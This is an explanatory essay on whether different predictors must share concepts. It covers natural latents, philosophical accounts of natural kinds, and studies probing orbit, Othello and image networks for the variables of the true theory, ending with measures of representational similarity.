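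*Sparsity*, the preference for representations in which most numbers are zero, also favours a and b in the first table. Across the seven animals, they have seven nonzero values, while the rotated pair, u and v, has eleven. But this depends on how many of each animal the zoo keeps. With six ducks instead of one, a and b would have 17 nonzero values and u and v only 16, so sparsity would favour u and v.

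## When must any good predictor contain a given concept?

John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that many different minds in the same environment will settle on the same concepts. An *abstraction* here is a summary that leaves out most of a system's detail but keeps what helps to predict other things. To predict where a ship will be tomorrow, for example, we need its position, speed and heading, but not the arrangement of its cargo.

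The rotated zoo program seems to count against the hypothesis, because it makes the same predictions as the original with different internal variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, accept that this can happen, and ask when a variable in one model must still be a function of the variables in any other model that predicts equally well.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every combination of values, but their models may explain the observations with different *latent variables*, which are variables in a model that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions that a latent variable Λ might meet.

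Λ *mediates* between the observations if they are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

If we don't know whether a die is loaded, for example, the first hundred rolls help us predict the next hundred, but they no longer help once we know the die's exact bias.

Λ is *redundant* if each observation alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, in a photograph of a red bicycle, we can tell the bicycle's colour from any small patch of its frame.

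A *natural latent* is a variable that meets both conditions. Redundancy resembles Slater's cliquish stability, in which a few properties of a cluster indicate the rest. Mediation is an additional requirement. Either a front leg or a hind leg may be enough to identify an animal as a horse, but even among horses, a long front leg suggests a long hind leg. "Horse" therefore doesn't mediate between the legs, and the variable would also need to include at least the animal's size.

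### The two theorems

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any variable that mediates between two observations determines any variable that is redundant across them. Intuitively, everything the observations have in common must pass through the mediator. A redundant variable is something they have in common, so the mediator must contain it.

Suppose both conditions hold exactly. Let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ the redundant variable, and fix a value of Λ. Then X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both always equal Λ′. If Λ′ takes a particular value with probability q, then the probability that both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) take that value is q² because they are independent, and q because they are equal. So q² = q, which means that q is 0 or 1, and each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

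If two variables are both natural latents for the same observations, each therefore determines the other. They sort the possibilities into the same cells and differ only in how they label those cells, so the partition is not a matter of convention.

The second theorem concerns translation. Suppose Alice's and Bob's predictions agree and both of their latent variables mediate. Then Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

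The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent variable. It mediates, because once we know X₁, we cannot learn any more about it from X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also have used X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ alone as well, which makes it redundant.

Bob's choice also shows how weak the guarantee is. If he uses X₁, he has memorised an entire observation. Someone could compute Alice's concept from his variable, but he may never have done so, and the computation could be very difficult. Even if every good predictor must contain the information in a natural latent, the latent need not be a real unit of any of them.

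### Temperature and coin flips

In a sealed container of gas at equilibrium, the unknown temperature is at least approximately a natural latent. Here X₁ and X₂ are the exact positions and velocities of the molecules in two well-separated regions, each with a very large number of molecules. We can estimate the temperature precisely from either region, so temperature is nearly redundant. Because the molecules move chaotically, once we know the temperature we can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of the other, so temperature also nearly mediates between them. Wentworth and Lorell argue this intuitively and do not calculate the errors.

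The argument assumes that the temperature could have been different. If all the gases in a predictor's data were at 20 °C, the two regions would be independent from the start, and the predictor would need no variable for temperature. The concepts a model needs therefore depend on what varies in its data.

Wentworth and Lorell do calculate the error for a simpler example. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, and the second batch nearly always has the same majority.

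They measure the error as the average number of bits of information about the first majority still missing after someone sees the second batch. The error is 0.058 bits. This is about what we should expect, since 1,000 flips reveal the bias to within roughly 0.03. The majority is in real doubt only when the bias is that close to one half, which happens about 6% of the time, and then about one bit is missing.

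The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so by the first theorem it should nearly determine the majority. In the theorem's approximate version, the error is at most the mediator's error plus twice the redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits. The error calculated directly is about 0.04 bits, about a third of the bound.

Carol's majority is close to redundant, but it is not a natural latent because it does not mediate between the two batches. If 900 of the first 1,000 flips were heads, we should expect about 900 heads in the second batch, but if we knew only the majority, we would just expect more than 500. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than one bit.

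The bias comes closer to being a natural latent if we round it, since no finite number of flips reveals it to ten decimal places. But rounding helps only if each observation is a large batch of flips. A single flip gives very little information about the bias, so the bias would be far from redundant if we treated every flip as a separate observation.

### What prediction fixes in a four-state world

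We can apply the theorems to the world that cycles through states 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the present state as X₁ and the next state as X₂. X₁ and X₂ determine each other, so the full present state is redundant. It also mediates, because knowing it leaves no uncertainty about either observation. The full state is therefore a natural latent, and any variable that mediates must distinguish all four states.

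The present state's group under odd/even is also redundant, since we can work it out from the next state. But it does not mediate between the two states, because if we know only that the present state is odd, the next could be 2 or 4, and learning that the present state is 1 tells us which. The same is true of low/high and outer/inner. A good predictor must represent the present state, but it can do so with any two of the three pairs, so it doesn't need any particular one.

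A different law can single out one of the terms. Suppose each odd state leads to either even state with equal probability, and each even state leads to either odd state with equal probability.

| Variable | In the cycle | In the world with random jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Full present state | redundant and mediates | mediates only |
| Odd/even | redundant only | redundant and mediates |
| Low/high | redundant only | neither |
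| Outer/inner | redundant only | neither |

In the second world, odd/even is the natural latent. If a sender has only two words, the best possible predictions require one for odd states and one for even states, because any other division mixes states with different futures. Two senders with two words each can still use low/high and outer/inner, in which case the listener can work out odd/even only by combining their words.

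Wentworth and Lorell similarly expect minds in general to represent natural latents when predicting some observations from others with limited bandwidth, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between those observations. This is an intuition, not one of their theorems. The argument is also weaker for a network whose representation has far more capacity than its task requires.

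### Limits of the theorems

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observations are independent given some quantity that we can calculate from either of them. The golden mean process, which never produces two 1s in a row, fails this condition. When the second of two neighbouring symbols is 0, the first could be 0 or 1, so a quantity that we can calculate from either symbol must have the same value in both cases. The quantity is therefore constant, and the symbols are not independent given a constant, because they are correlated.

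Yet anyone who predicts this process perfectly from its past must track whether the last symbol was 0 or 1, because those two cases are its causal states. Alice loses her guarantee only because Bob may use any mediator, including the later symbol itself, which a predictor that has seen only the past cannot use. So a distinction can be necessary for prediction without being a natural latent.

The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob divide their observations in the same way. Suppose someone describes the four-state cycle by its present state and the number of steps it moves next, instead of by its present and next states. This description contains the same information, but the number of steps is always one, so the two observations are independent and the only natural latent is a constant.

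Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separate in space or time. Requiring this separation would exclude the number of steps, which compares two moments. The requirement may be reasonable for creatures that sense one place and time after another, but it does not follow from the theorems.

They also require Alice's and Bob's predictions to agree exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers predictions that agree only approximately. For example, suppose Alice is certain that two random billion-bit files are identical, while Bob allows a one-in-a-million chance that they are unrelated. The log-ratio of Alice's probabilities to Bob's, averaged over the cases Alice expects, is only about a millionth of a bit.

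For Alice, the contents of the first file are a natural latent. Bob could use a variable that equals the contents if the files match and "unrelated" otherwise. This variable mediates between the files in his model, but under his probabilities it leaves an average of 1,000 bits of the first file unknown. The translation still works perfectly in all but one case in a million, so the failure is serious only if the rare cases matter.

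A natural kind has many members, whereas a natural latent connects the parts of a single system. A marker's redness may be a natural latent over its parts, and a car's redness over its parts, but this does not explain why the marker and the car are the same colour. That question motivated *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, which presents a theorem that a robust natural latent for a mixture of distributions is also natural for each distribution in the mixture. Any attempt to get from natural latents to kinds such as mammals raises a similar question.

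Finally, the theorems are about probabilistic models, and a trained network does not come with two agreed observations and a latent variable that mediates between them. A researcher could choose two parts of an input, such as two patches of a photograph, and test whether a feature meets both conditions. *Natural Latents* reports no such test. It cites more general evidence that concepts converge: babies learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks appear to represent human concepts, and engineers have had some success combining parts of different networks. This evidence fits the hypothesis, but similar senses or similar training data could also explain it.

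### Does the agreement come from the world?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds themselves are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", for example, even if an otherwise identical system with a colour camera does.

Goals can have the same effect. In one of the essay's examples, two programs change the colours of pixels on a six-by-six grid. The first earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The second earns points for black pixels in the central square and white ones around the edge. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably develop the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "middle" and "rim". A program with plenty of memory might use no categories and store a separate instruction for each pixel.

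Wentworth and Lorell's theorems do not predict agreement in this game. If the pixels start out random and independent, no part of the grid carries information about any other, so the only natural latent is a constant. The example is therefore consistent with the theorems, but it shows that a system can need categories that nothing in its environment singles out. O'Connor's vervets, which have a single category for leopards and human hunters, are a similar case. The hypothesis is interesting only if the environment does single out many of the concepts people care about.

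In the discussion below the essay, a defender of the hypothesis replies that systems with different goals and constraints should still converge on the same abstractions, as long as their goals require general capabilities and the systems acquire them. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, but found both concepts useful once they became capable enough. On this view, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and narrower or less capable systems use some of them.

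The defender accepts that it would count against the hypothesis if systems with different goals did not converge on the same concepts. This makes the hypothesis testable, but only if we can measure a system's general capability without looking at its concepts. Otherwise, someone could dismiss any system with unfamiliar concepts as not yet capable enough.

In *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, Millidge (2021) defines abstractions relative to goals, judging a summary by the "queries" that people want it to answer. We answer each query from the summary, assuming as little as possible about everything else, and measure how far the answers are from those we would get from the full system. A gas's average energy is enough to answer many of a scientist's questions about the container, but not to predict which molecules will collide. Millidge calls an abstraction "natural" if it serves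 many different queries. He expects such abstractions to exist because, when many parts interact, most of the detail disappears and only a few quantities, such as total energy, remain.

### Kinds as bottlenecks

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, starts from a problem with the simple view that natural kinds are whatever categories best serve our aims. On that view, if our only aim had been to pick out three particular ceiling fans and a geranium, those four things would have formed a natural kind, which seems absurd.

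We can avoid this result by counting only the aims of prediction and explanation, but the kinds still depend on what scientists happen to study. Animals that live in the same place can have more similar tooth wear than members of the same species, so scientists who studied only tooth wear might have no use for the concept of species.

She therefore proposes that natural kinds correspond to the categories that serve both actual inquirers and most "neighbouring agents", whose epistemic aims and cognitive capacities differ somewhat from ours. Inquirers with many different purposes arrive at these same categories.

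Franklin-Hall gives two reasons why our universe has such bottlenecks. First, properties come in clusters, so inquirers who care about different properties often find the same groups. Second, some things contribute to many processes. Neurons, for example, help explain the behaviour of systems from snail ganglia to seal cerebella, so inquirers who study very different behaviours still need the category "neuron".

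Her account excludes conventional partitions. We could have divided the night sky into other constellations that were just as useful for navigation, and neighbouring agents who grew up with those would do better with them. The words used to describe the four-state cycle are conventional in the same way. Learners who already use low/high and outer/inner don't need odd/even, but every learner must distinguish the four states.

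In the second theorem, Wentworth and Lorell hold the aim fixed, since everyone must predict the same two observations, but they allow any latent variable that mediates between the two. Franklin-Hall's test also lets the aims vary, but only among agents fairly similar to us.

### Why Franklin-Hall calls this anti-realism

Franklin-Hall counts a theory as realist only if facts about which kinds are natural do not depend on us in any way. Her own theory does not meet this standard. We determine which agents are close enough to count as neighbours. She also thinks her definition is correct because it fits our considered commitments about what classifications are for, including the wish to leave future scientists with categories they can use. If humans had been different enough, different kinds would have been natural, even if nothing else in the universe had changed.

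She accepts this because she thinks realists cannot explain how scientists came to know the natural kinds. Scientists' interests influence their categories. The philosopher Robin Hendry suggests, for example, that if early chemists had cared more about reaction speeds, they might have classified elements partly by atomic weight instead of by atomic number alone. Realists say the natural kinds do not depend on our interests. So if our categories match those kinds, we seem to have been extremely lucky in what we found interesting.

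Franklin-Hall rejects the reply that scientific success guides us towards the right interests, because inquirers with very different interests would succeed just as well by their own standards. Someone interested in every detail might put each animal in its own category, while someone interested only in the broadest patterns might use far fewer categories than we do.

But a realist can use her bottlenecks to explain the match. If many different interests lead to the same category, finding it does not take much luck. She explains why they do by appealing to clusters of properties and to causes with many effects. She assumes realism about the properties, at least for the sake of argument, and takes no position on whether the causal order depends on minds. A realist can say that this structure makes a category natural, and that agreement between inquirers is only evidence of it, just as agreement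 between thermometers of different designs is only evidence of a room's temperature.

Franklin-Hall would ask how the realist knows that natural kinds are clusters or causal structures. She argues that philosophers choose such definitions partly to fit the sciences they already respect. Boyd's account, for example, is popular among philosophers of biology because organisms of one species differ too much to share a strict essence. If so, the realist would need luck to have chosen the right definition.

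This objection works well against the claim that the universe itself settles what "natural kind" means, but less well against the claim that a particular category follows a real division. In the world with random jumps, someone has to choose to compare the present state with the next one. Once they do, the law of that world makes odd/even the natural latent, whatever their other interests are.

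## Do accurate networks learn the variables of the true theory?

In the four-state worlds, we could work out from the law which variables a good predictor needed. Researchers can do much the same for planetary motion and board games, because they already know the rules. They train a network to make predictions, then compare its internal variables with those of the true theory.

Planetary motion has two well-known sets of variables. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a force between the sun and the planet,

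F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. The network received only positions at regular intervals. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. The mean squared error of its one-step-ahead predictions was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating the last position.

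The researchers then *fine-tuned* the network to output the force on a planet, which means they trained it further on a small dataset for this new task. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the recorded moments, and the network's predictions for the other moments were poor.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of other systems. To find out what law these predictions implied, they used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the predictions.

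| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not include the distance. The researchers repeated the procedure with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. With the oracle, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

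Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and if its predictions follow no simple formula, the search will probably return a different, poorly fitting formula for each sample. The table is good evidence that the predictions are far from Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network switches between laws.

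The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the transformer had to infer the masses from the orbits. A light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, and the simulations left out the planets' pull on one another. So a network could predict these orbits almost perfectly without any variable for a planet's mass.

This does not explain the whole failure. In the solar-system task, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. Its predictions implied that the force was proportional to m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong.

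### The inductive bias probe

The force task is one case of a more general test. When a few examples fit many generalisations, a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. If the network sorts its inputs by the states of the true theory, it should also generalise by those states. Vafa and colleagues' *inductive bias probe* checks this on many small artificial datasets. Like the induction test, it uses new properties because they provide stronger evidence than success on the trained task.

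To use the probe, a researcher has to propose a *world model*, a function φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. If the number of states is finite, φ is a partition of the inputs. The researcher gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs, and records its predictions m(x) for other inputs. After doing this for 100 random labellings, the researcher calculates two scores:

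Respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

Distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

The first score is low if the network separates states that are the same in the world model, and the second is low if the network merges states that are different. A network that gave every input the same label would score high on the first and low on the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

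In the simplest world, the *lattice*, an agent moves along a line of up to five positions, starting at position 1. The network receives a list of moves, each left, right or stay. The lists "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so a network that has learned a label for the first should give the same label to the second. The list "right, right" ends at position 3, which has its own random label.

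Their other world is the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network again receives only the list of moves, and the state is the whole board.

Five kinds of network learned to predict moves in both worlds, and their highest-ranked moves were nearly always legal. The table gives their probe scores, with those of untrained networks of the same kind in brackets.

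| Network | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 (0.35) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.80 (0.99) |
| LSTM | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.72) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.61 (0.68) |
| Transformer | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.70 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.84) |
| Mamba | 0.57 (0.26) | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.30) | 0.73 (0.93) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 (0.24) | 0.86 (0.79) | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.69 (0.90) |

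On the five-position lattice, learning to predict moves improved both scores for every network except the transformer, which became slightly worse at distinguishing states. The other four networks may have done better because, unlike a transformer, they have to carry the position forward in a running summary.

In Othello, training made every network worse at distinguishing boards. An untrained network can score well on this measure just because its outputs are erratic, as the RNN's low score for respecting state suggests. But the trained networks also merged different boards in a systematic way.

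### Grouping by legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped together states with the same legal next moves. On the lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 allow all three moves, but the agent cannot move left from 1 or right from 5. The groups {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5} are therefore enough to predict which moves are legal next. Predicting which longer sequences are legal requires telling all five positions apart, because the agent can move left twice from position 3 but only once from position 2.

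The researchers calculated the distinguishing score separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 and 0.63, and Mamba scored 0.49 and 0.73. All five networks scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves in both worlds. When the researchers fine-tuned Mamba to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. The networks tended to merge things that called for the same response, as O'Connor's vervets did.

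The tendency was only partial, since a network that sorted boards purely by legal moves would have scored 0 on the first kind of pair. Similarity between states may also explain some of it. On the lattice, two positions with the same legal moves are on average 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 steps for two positions with different ones. Othello boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike, too. A network that generalised to similar states would therefore show some of the same gap, even if it didn't use legal moves to sort them.

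Other results from the same networks better support the idea that they represent the board. The researchers fine-tuned them to report which colour had more discs, which colour was ahead along the edges, and whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half. Networks that had learned to predict moves did better than untrained ones in every case. On the first task, for example, the transformer was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for its untrained counterpart.

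The probe's scores also depend on how many labelled examples the network gets. When the number rose from 10 to 500, the transformer's score for respecting state fell from 0.86 to 0.58, while its score for distinguishing state rose from 0.36 to 0.85. Neither score therefore measures a fixed amount of knowledge about the board.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

Earlier researchers had looked directly for a representation of the board inside an Othello network. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves had one, and that it affected the network's predictions. The representation seemed nonlinear, because linear probes for black, white and empty squares did badly.

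In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square of an Othello board as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move ("mine"), or holding a disc of the opponent ("yours").

| What the probe reports | Kind of probe | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | linear | 75.0% |
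| Black, white or empty | nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | linear | 99.6% |

Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc belongs to the player about to move exactly when c · s = +1. A probe has to multiply by s to get from "mine" to "black", but a linear probe can only compute weighted sums. The two descriptions contain the same information once we know whose turn it is. They are related in the same way as "green" and "grue", with the turn in place of the date.

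*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes "mine" and "yours" as more natural labels than "black" and "white", because the rule for legal moves mentions only the player's own discs and the opponent's. A network that used "black" and "white" would need a separate version of the rule for each player. The structure of the task therefore gives a reason to prefer "mine" and "yours", although the researchers who first looked for a representation of the board in the network had chosen "black" and "white".

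Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses these variables, which makes them real units of this model. They changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the probe's direction to the network's activity, then compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when they left its activity alone.

Learned features also seem to depend more on the game than on the names of its moves. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two games were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. Rotating one set to best match the other in each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way.

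These networks were not trained to represent the board, and a list of legal next moves would have been enough for each prediction. They may represent more partly because later predictions reuse earlier computations. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, in which training adjusts the computation at each move only to improve the next prediction. The myopic network represented the board much less, but it also predicted moves less well, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

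The board does not fully explain how the network plays. Nanda and colleagues found that, towards the end of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, which suggests that the network can also use some shortcut. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability such a network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

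The training games matter as well. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a network trained on championship games, instead of random legal ones, would predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. Strong players choose only some of the legal moves, so their games provide less evidence about the rules.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, which started out random. The lists for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike at first than those for distant bins, and the network had to learn any similarity during training.

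A linear probe of the trained network recovered a bin's position with an R² of only 0.86. When Liu and colleagues plotted the positions recovered from a circular orbit, they got four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such a map. However, the network could also have stored positions nonlinearly.

To see what produces a good map, they trained small networks on one-dimensional waves. With D training tokens and V bins, the error of the map was roughly

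1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Larger networks helped very little.

The alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates themselves. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the network predicted further ahead from its own predictions, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the best settings for each method, continuous coordinates then gave more accurate predictions than bins.

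The last change was to the network's *context length*, the number of earlier positions it receives. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions has to calculate this bend, which is proportional to the force, but one given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of variable.

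| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force (R²) | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and direction of the ellipse (R²) | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Prediction error | higher | lower |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The networks use different variables, and the Keplerian one predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues think this is because the Keplerian network fits a curve to many points, which makes it less sensitive to noise. If we had chosen between them by accuracy, we would have picked the network that represents forces less precisely.

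The Newtonian result is also narrower than it looks. The sun's gravity had the same strength in every orbit, so the planet's position, which both networks received as an input, was enough to determine the force. The probes show that the short context made the network re-express this information in a form from which the force could be read linearly. Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing the network's force variable changed its predictions, although Nanda and colleagues had run that test with the board.

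In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the sun's mass varied from half to five times that of our sun. Because a heavier sun bends a planet's path more, two positions are not enough to predict the next. A network would need at least a third position to estimate the sun's pull, so one with a context of two could not have solved the original problem.

### One picture, two networks

The Othello and orbit studies compare a network with a theory, whereas *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so a single picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each internal unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture.

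The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. The researchers then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures were effectively identical.

The bred network has left-right symmetry in its early layers and separate units that correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth, while nothing in the trained network is symmetrical until the output. Varying one weight in the bred network opens and closes the mouth, and varying another makes the skull wink. Varying single weights in the trained network produces meaningless distortions.

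Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured*, because it handles a single regularity in several disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because things that should vary separately affect one another. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce such representations. They cite another team that studied an Othello network and found many local rules instead of one general rule for flipping discs. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to A4 and there were discs on B4 and C4.

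A simple rotation, like the one between the two versions of the zoo program, is unlikely to explain why the trained network seems to lack the tidy variables. To test this, the researchers looked at other combinations of units and moved the weights in random directions. The trained skull still broke up, and the bred skull still changed in meaningful ways.

The experiment proves that two networks can agree on every input and still be organised differently, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in large models, because it involves a few small pictures and visitors to Picbreeder had favoured networks whose variations looked interesting. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. Kumar and colleagues present the hypothesis as a reason for concern and accept that training on many more pictures might produce a unified representation.

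### What a failed transfer test shows

A network can use a variable to make predictions without relying on it to generalise new labels. The Othello transformers are the clearest example. Probes recover the board almost perfectly, and changing the board variables changes the predicted moves. Yet a similar transformer that learns a new label for one list of moves does not reliably apply it to another list that leads to the same board. Someone who had seen only the result with new labels might have concluded that such networks have no variable for the board.

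Fine-tuning can also damage the variable it is meant to reveal. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built small networks by hand to compute |x|, the distance of x from zero, with a single mechanism for both signs. They then fine-tuned the networks back and forth between two slopes, using only positive values of x, and tested them on negative values. These networks kept the two sides consistent much better than ordinary trained ones, but fine-tuning broke the shared mechanism when the new slope was too far from the old one. A network that started with the right variable could therefore fail a transfer test because the change was too large.

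The random labels create a different problem in Othello. An experienced player who learns that one board has the label 1 may reasonably guess that a board with one different disc has it too. The player can see the difference but would score lower on distinguishing states. The probe's ideal learner treats all boards as unrelated, which requires more than representing each board correctly.

For planets, the result also depends on how the researcher describes the state. In the finite version of the probe, only the partition matters, so "black" and "mine" give the same scores if they group the same lists of moves. But for orbits, which vary continuously, Vafa and colleagues used labels that were linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then checked whether the network's predictions were close together for the same pairs of inputs as an oracle's.

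A network that represented each orbit by its ellipse and the planet's place on it could encode all the information about position and velocity. But position and velocity would be complicated functions of the network's variables, so it might generalise poorly to labels that are simple functions of Newton's variables. It would then fail the test even though its variables are correct for every orbit in its data. Vafa and colleagues accept that having to specify a world model in advance is a limitation of their method.

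None of this shows that the original orbit network had learned Newton's theory. It got the force wrong even in the solar-system task where the masses did not matter, and Liu and colleagues found a defect in its map of space that could explain why. The failure is good evidence that the network does not readily generalise by force, as a physicist would want it to. To find out whether it has some other correct set of variables, researchers would have to test each candidate separately.

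Sometimes the data fit several possible theories. Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1, the function |x| is identical to a triangle wave, which rises and falls in straight lines forever. A network trained on that interval could have a single tidy mechanism for either function. The natural way to vary |x| is to change its slope, while the natural way to vary the wave may be to change its frequency. A test designed around |x| would therefore fail a network that had learned the wave, even though both functions fit every training example.

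## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same representation?

Nobody has a complete theory of photographs or everyday text whose variables researchers could look for inside a network, but researchers can compare networks with one another. If networks with different designs and training data repeatedly learn the same representation, one possible explanation is the structure of the world.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, photographs and captions are shadows of the events behind them. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a similar prediction about individual concepts, whereas Huh and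 colleagues compare whole representations.

### Measuring similarity

Two networks may represent the same photograph with number lists of different lengths, and even lists of equal length may differ by a rotation. Researchers therefore compare which inputs have similar representations within each network.

Huh and colleagues mainly use *neighbour overlap* to compare two networks. Both networks receive the same n items. For each item, we find its k nearest neighbours in each representation and calculate the share that appear in both. The overlap is the average share over all items. Suppose two small networks each represent six animals, using one number per animal.

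| | Trout | Salmon | Sparrow | Bat | Horse | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

With k = 1, the overlap is 1, because in both networks the trout and salmon are nearest neighbours, as are the sparrow and bat, and the horse and zebra. With k = 2, it falls to 0.5, because every animal's second neighbour differs between the networks. Unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.4 for k = 2.

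*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) takes all the items' positions into account at once. We first subtract the average representation from each item's representation. For each network, we then make a table K of the inner products of all pairs of items, where an inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up. CKA treats the two tables as long lists and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

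CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) · K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² · Σ K_B(i, j)²), summed over all pairs i, j.

CKA equals 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other. For the six animals it is only about 0.25, because the two networks place different pairs of animals in the middle and large distances dominate the sums. CKA is therefore a more global measure than neighbour overlap with a small k, which is local.

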